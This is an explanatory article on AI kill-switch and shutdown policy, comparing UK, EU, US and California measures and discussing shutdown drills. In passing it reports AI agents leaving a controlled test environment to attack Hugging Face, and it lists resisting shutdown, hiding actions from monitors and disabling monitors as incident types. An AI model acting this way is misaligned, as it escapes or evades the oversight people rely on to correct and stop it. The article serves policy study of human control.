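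It is easy to plan a shutdown drill without specifying how long the stop should last. A ten-minute stop shows that the command arrived, but a two-day stop may reveal a scheduled task that restarts the agent at midnight. The longer stop also shows whether the company can manage without the agent. If two invoices arrive every minute and four accountants can each handle 12 an hour, 576 are waiting by the end of an eight-hour day. Managers then have a strong reason to restart the agent before anybody knows what went wrong.

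A long drill on an essential service could do harm, so organisers may have to start with one office or a small share of the work. They should also decide in advance who can end the drill and what evidence would justify restarting the agent after a real emergency.

### What counts as a kill switch in law

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, said an AI kill switch "means a lot of things, depending on who you talk to" (The Tribune, *California Governor issues Executive Order to hasten AI safeguards and “kill-switch” framework*). Existing rules and proposals give very different people the power to stop a system.

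| Measure | Who may order a stop | What justifies it | Who tests the stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCSC advice, UK | The organisation that runs the agent | An incident that somebody detects or reports | The organisation itself |
| AI Act, Article 14, EU | The person who oversees the system | That person's judgement of the risk | Usually the developer, before sale |
| AI Kill Switch Act, US bill | The Secretary of Homeland Security | A serious incident that has already occurred | The government, after an order |
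| California's recommendations | State officials | Strong evidence of imminent catastrophe or of a serious risk of losing control | The developer, with independent checks |

In voluntary advice published on 20 August 2026, the NCSC told organisations that they should always be able to "pull the plug" immediately, and asked them to name the people responsible for each agent. Formal guidance will eventually replace this advice, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.

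Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is binding law, but it covers only "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Developers must design these systems so that the person in charge can bring them to a halt in a safe state, using a stop button or a similar procedure. The safe-state requirement is valuable because it makes developers consider what happens after the system stops. The EU has postponed the duty until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as machinery that already have their own safety laws. The payment agent would probably not count as high-risk.

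### Two American bills

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives on 23 July. It would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop. Lieu's draft, dated ten days earlier, would require these companies to be able to stop a model from answering, cut off users and shut the model down. Under the draft, the government would also consider milder measures, such as slowing the model or moving a service that depends on it to a backup.

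The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a stop after a "covered incident", such as unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage. Interfering with a lawful shutdown, hiding an action from a monitor, and pursuing a goal that the developer did not intend would also count. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force. Ignoring the order could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

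The definition has a gap because it excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that lawmakers cited the Hugging Face attack in support of the bill, but OpenAI's agents carried out that attack during an evaluation. A lawyer could argue that the test ended when the agents left their controlled environment, but a company could dispute this while the attack continued. The definition is also very broad in places. It might cover an agent that turns off a monitor during routine coding and does no other harm, although the government's response would have to be proportionate.

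The draft requires an audit after a company confirms that it has obeyed an order. It doesn't specify routine tests, so the first full test of a switch could be a real emergency. Regulators could fix this by requiring regular drills.

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would let the companies decide whether to stop a model. Kennedy wants every advanced model sold in the United States to have a switch in case humans lose control of it. On 16 September he asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, and Senator Rand Paul objected, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). One objection is enough to block such a request, so the result is little evidence of how many senators support the bill. Its prospects were already poor, because Congress had no timetable for voting on any of three AI bills, including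 Kennedy's, as Stanciuc's *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (2026) had reported a day earlier.

### California's order and the draft law

Newsom signed an executive order on 18 September. It gave officials and outside experts until 16 November to recommend changes to the law, but did not require companies to install anything (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*). He asked them to consider a switch that an independent organisation would check continually, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026). That would be a stronger testing requirement than any in Lieu's draft.

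The resulting recommendations would let the state order an immediate stop on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* adds that officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the danger and lift the order once the danger has passed. A developer could ask a court to suspend the order. The state's emergency office would investigate afterwards and update its safety guidance.

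Developers would also have to show that they can shut down their models, and would have to report critical incidents within 48 hours rather than the current 15 days, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The experts suggest that the state could assign auditors to companies, because auditors who depend on a company for work may hesitate to criticise it. A METR employee told a state hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI laboratories.

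These powers don't exist yet. On 23 November, Newsom said that his administration had drafted legislation and that he wanted lawmakers to pass it within 30 days, before he leaves office (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). Legislators can introduce new bills from 7 December. In 2024, Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of some powerful models to be able to shut them down fully.

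### Who should hold the switch?

Supporters of the AI Kill Switch Act point out that no law now guarantees that a company can shut down its most powerful models. In statements published by Congressman Ted Lieu's office, they also argue that a reliable shutdown mechanism helps business, because customers will trust an agent with more important work if its developer can stop it. The argument is plausible, and a duty on every large developer would remove the temptation to save money by leaving the mechanism out.

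Paul objects that nobody understands the technology well enough for such a broad rule. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. Lieu's bill largely avoids this problem because its high cost and revenue thresholds would exempt a small medical software company. But if the company's software runs on a large developer's model, an order to stop the model would also stop the prescription checks. The bill requires officials to consider the risk to critical infrastructure when they write the rules, but this helps only if hospitals have a working backup.

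Large technology companies criticised SB 1047 for its "technically infeasible requirements", as Jackson recalls in *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms'* (2025). A complete shutdown is infeasible for models that anyone can download, because the developer can't reach copies on other people's computers. The objection is much weaker for a model that runs only on servers the developer controls. A company that can't stop such a model has a serious safety problem whether or not the law requires a shutdown switch.

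Leaving the decision to companies, as Kennedy proposes, would be faster. Company staff know the system and can act within minutes, while the Secretary of Homeland Security would first have to consult two other senior officials. But a company loses money and research time when it stops a system. OpenAI's staff could have stopped the run in June and chose to continue, so a law that only required the company to have a shutdown switch would not have changed the outcome.

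A government power is therefore most useful when a company has time to act but refuses. Saxena describes California's proposed power as covering developers that "cannot or will not" contain a dangerous system. An order and a large fine may persuade a company that will not act, but if the company cannot act, officials need help from cloud providers, network operators and banks, which can cut off servers, connections and money. A shutdown drill that includes only the developer would leave out these organisations, which the state would need most.

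Gruetzemacher separates incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly from those in which it would be impossible. For the impossible cases, he calls for immediate investment in resilience to restrict what an AI system could attack. For example, a bank that limits the size of automated payments still protects its customers when nobody can find every copy of an AI agent.
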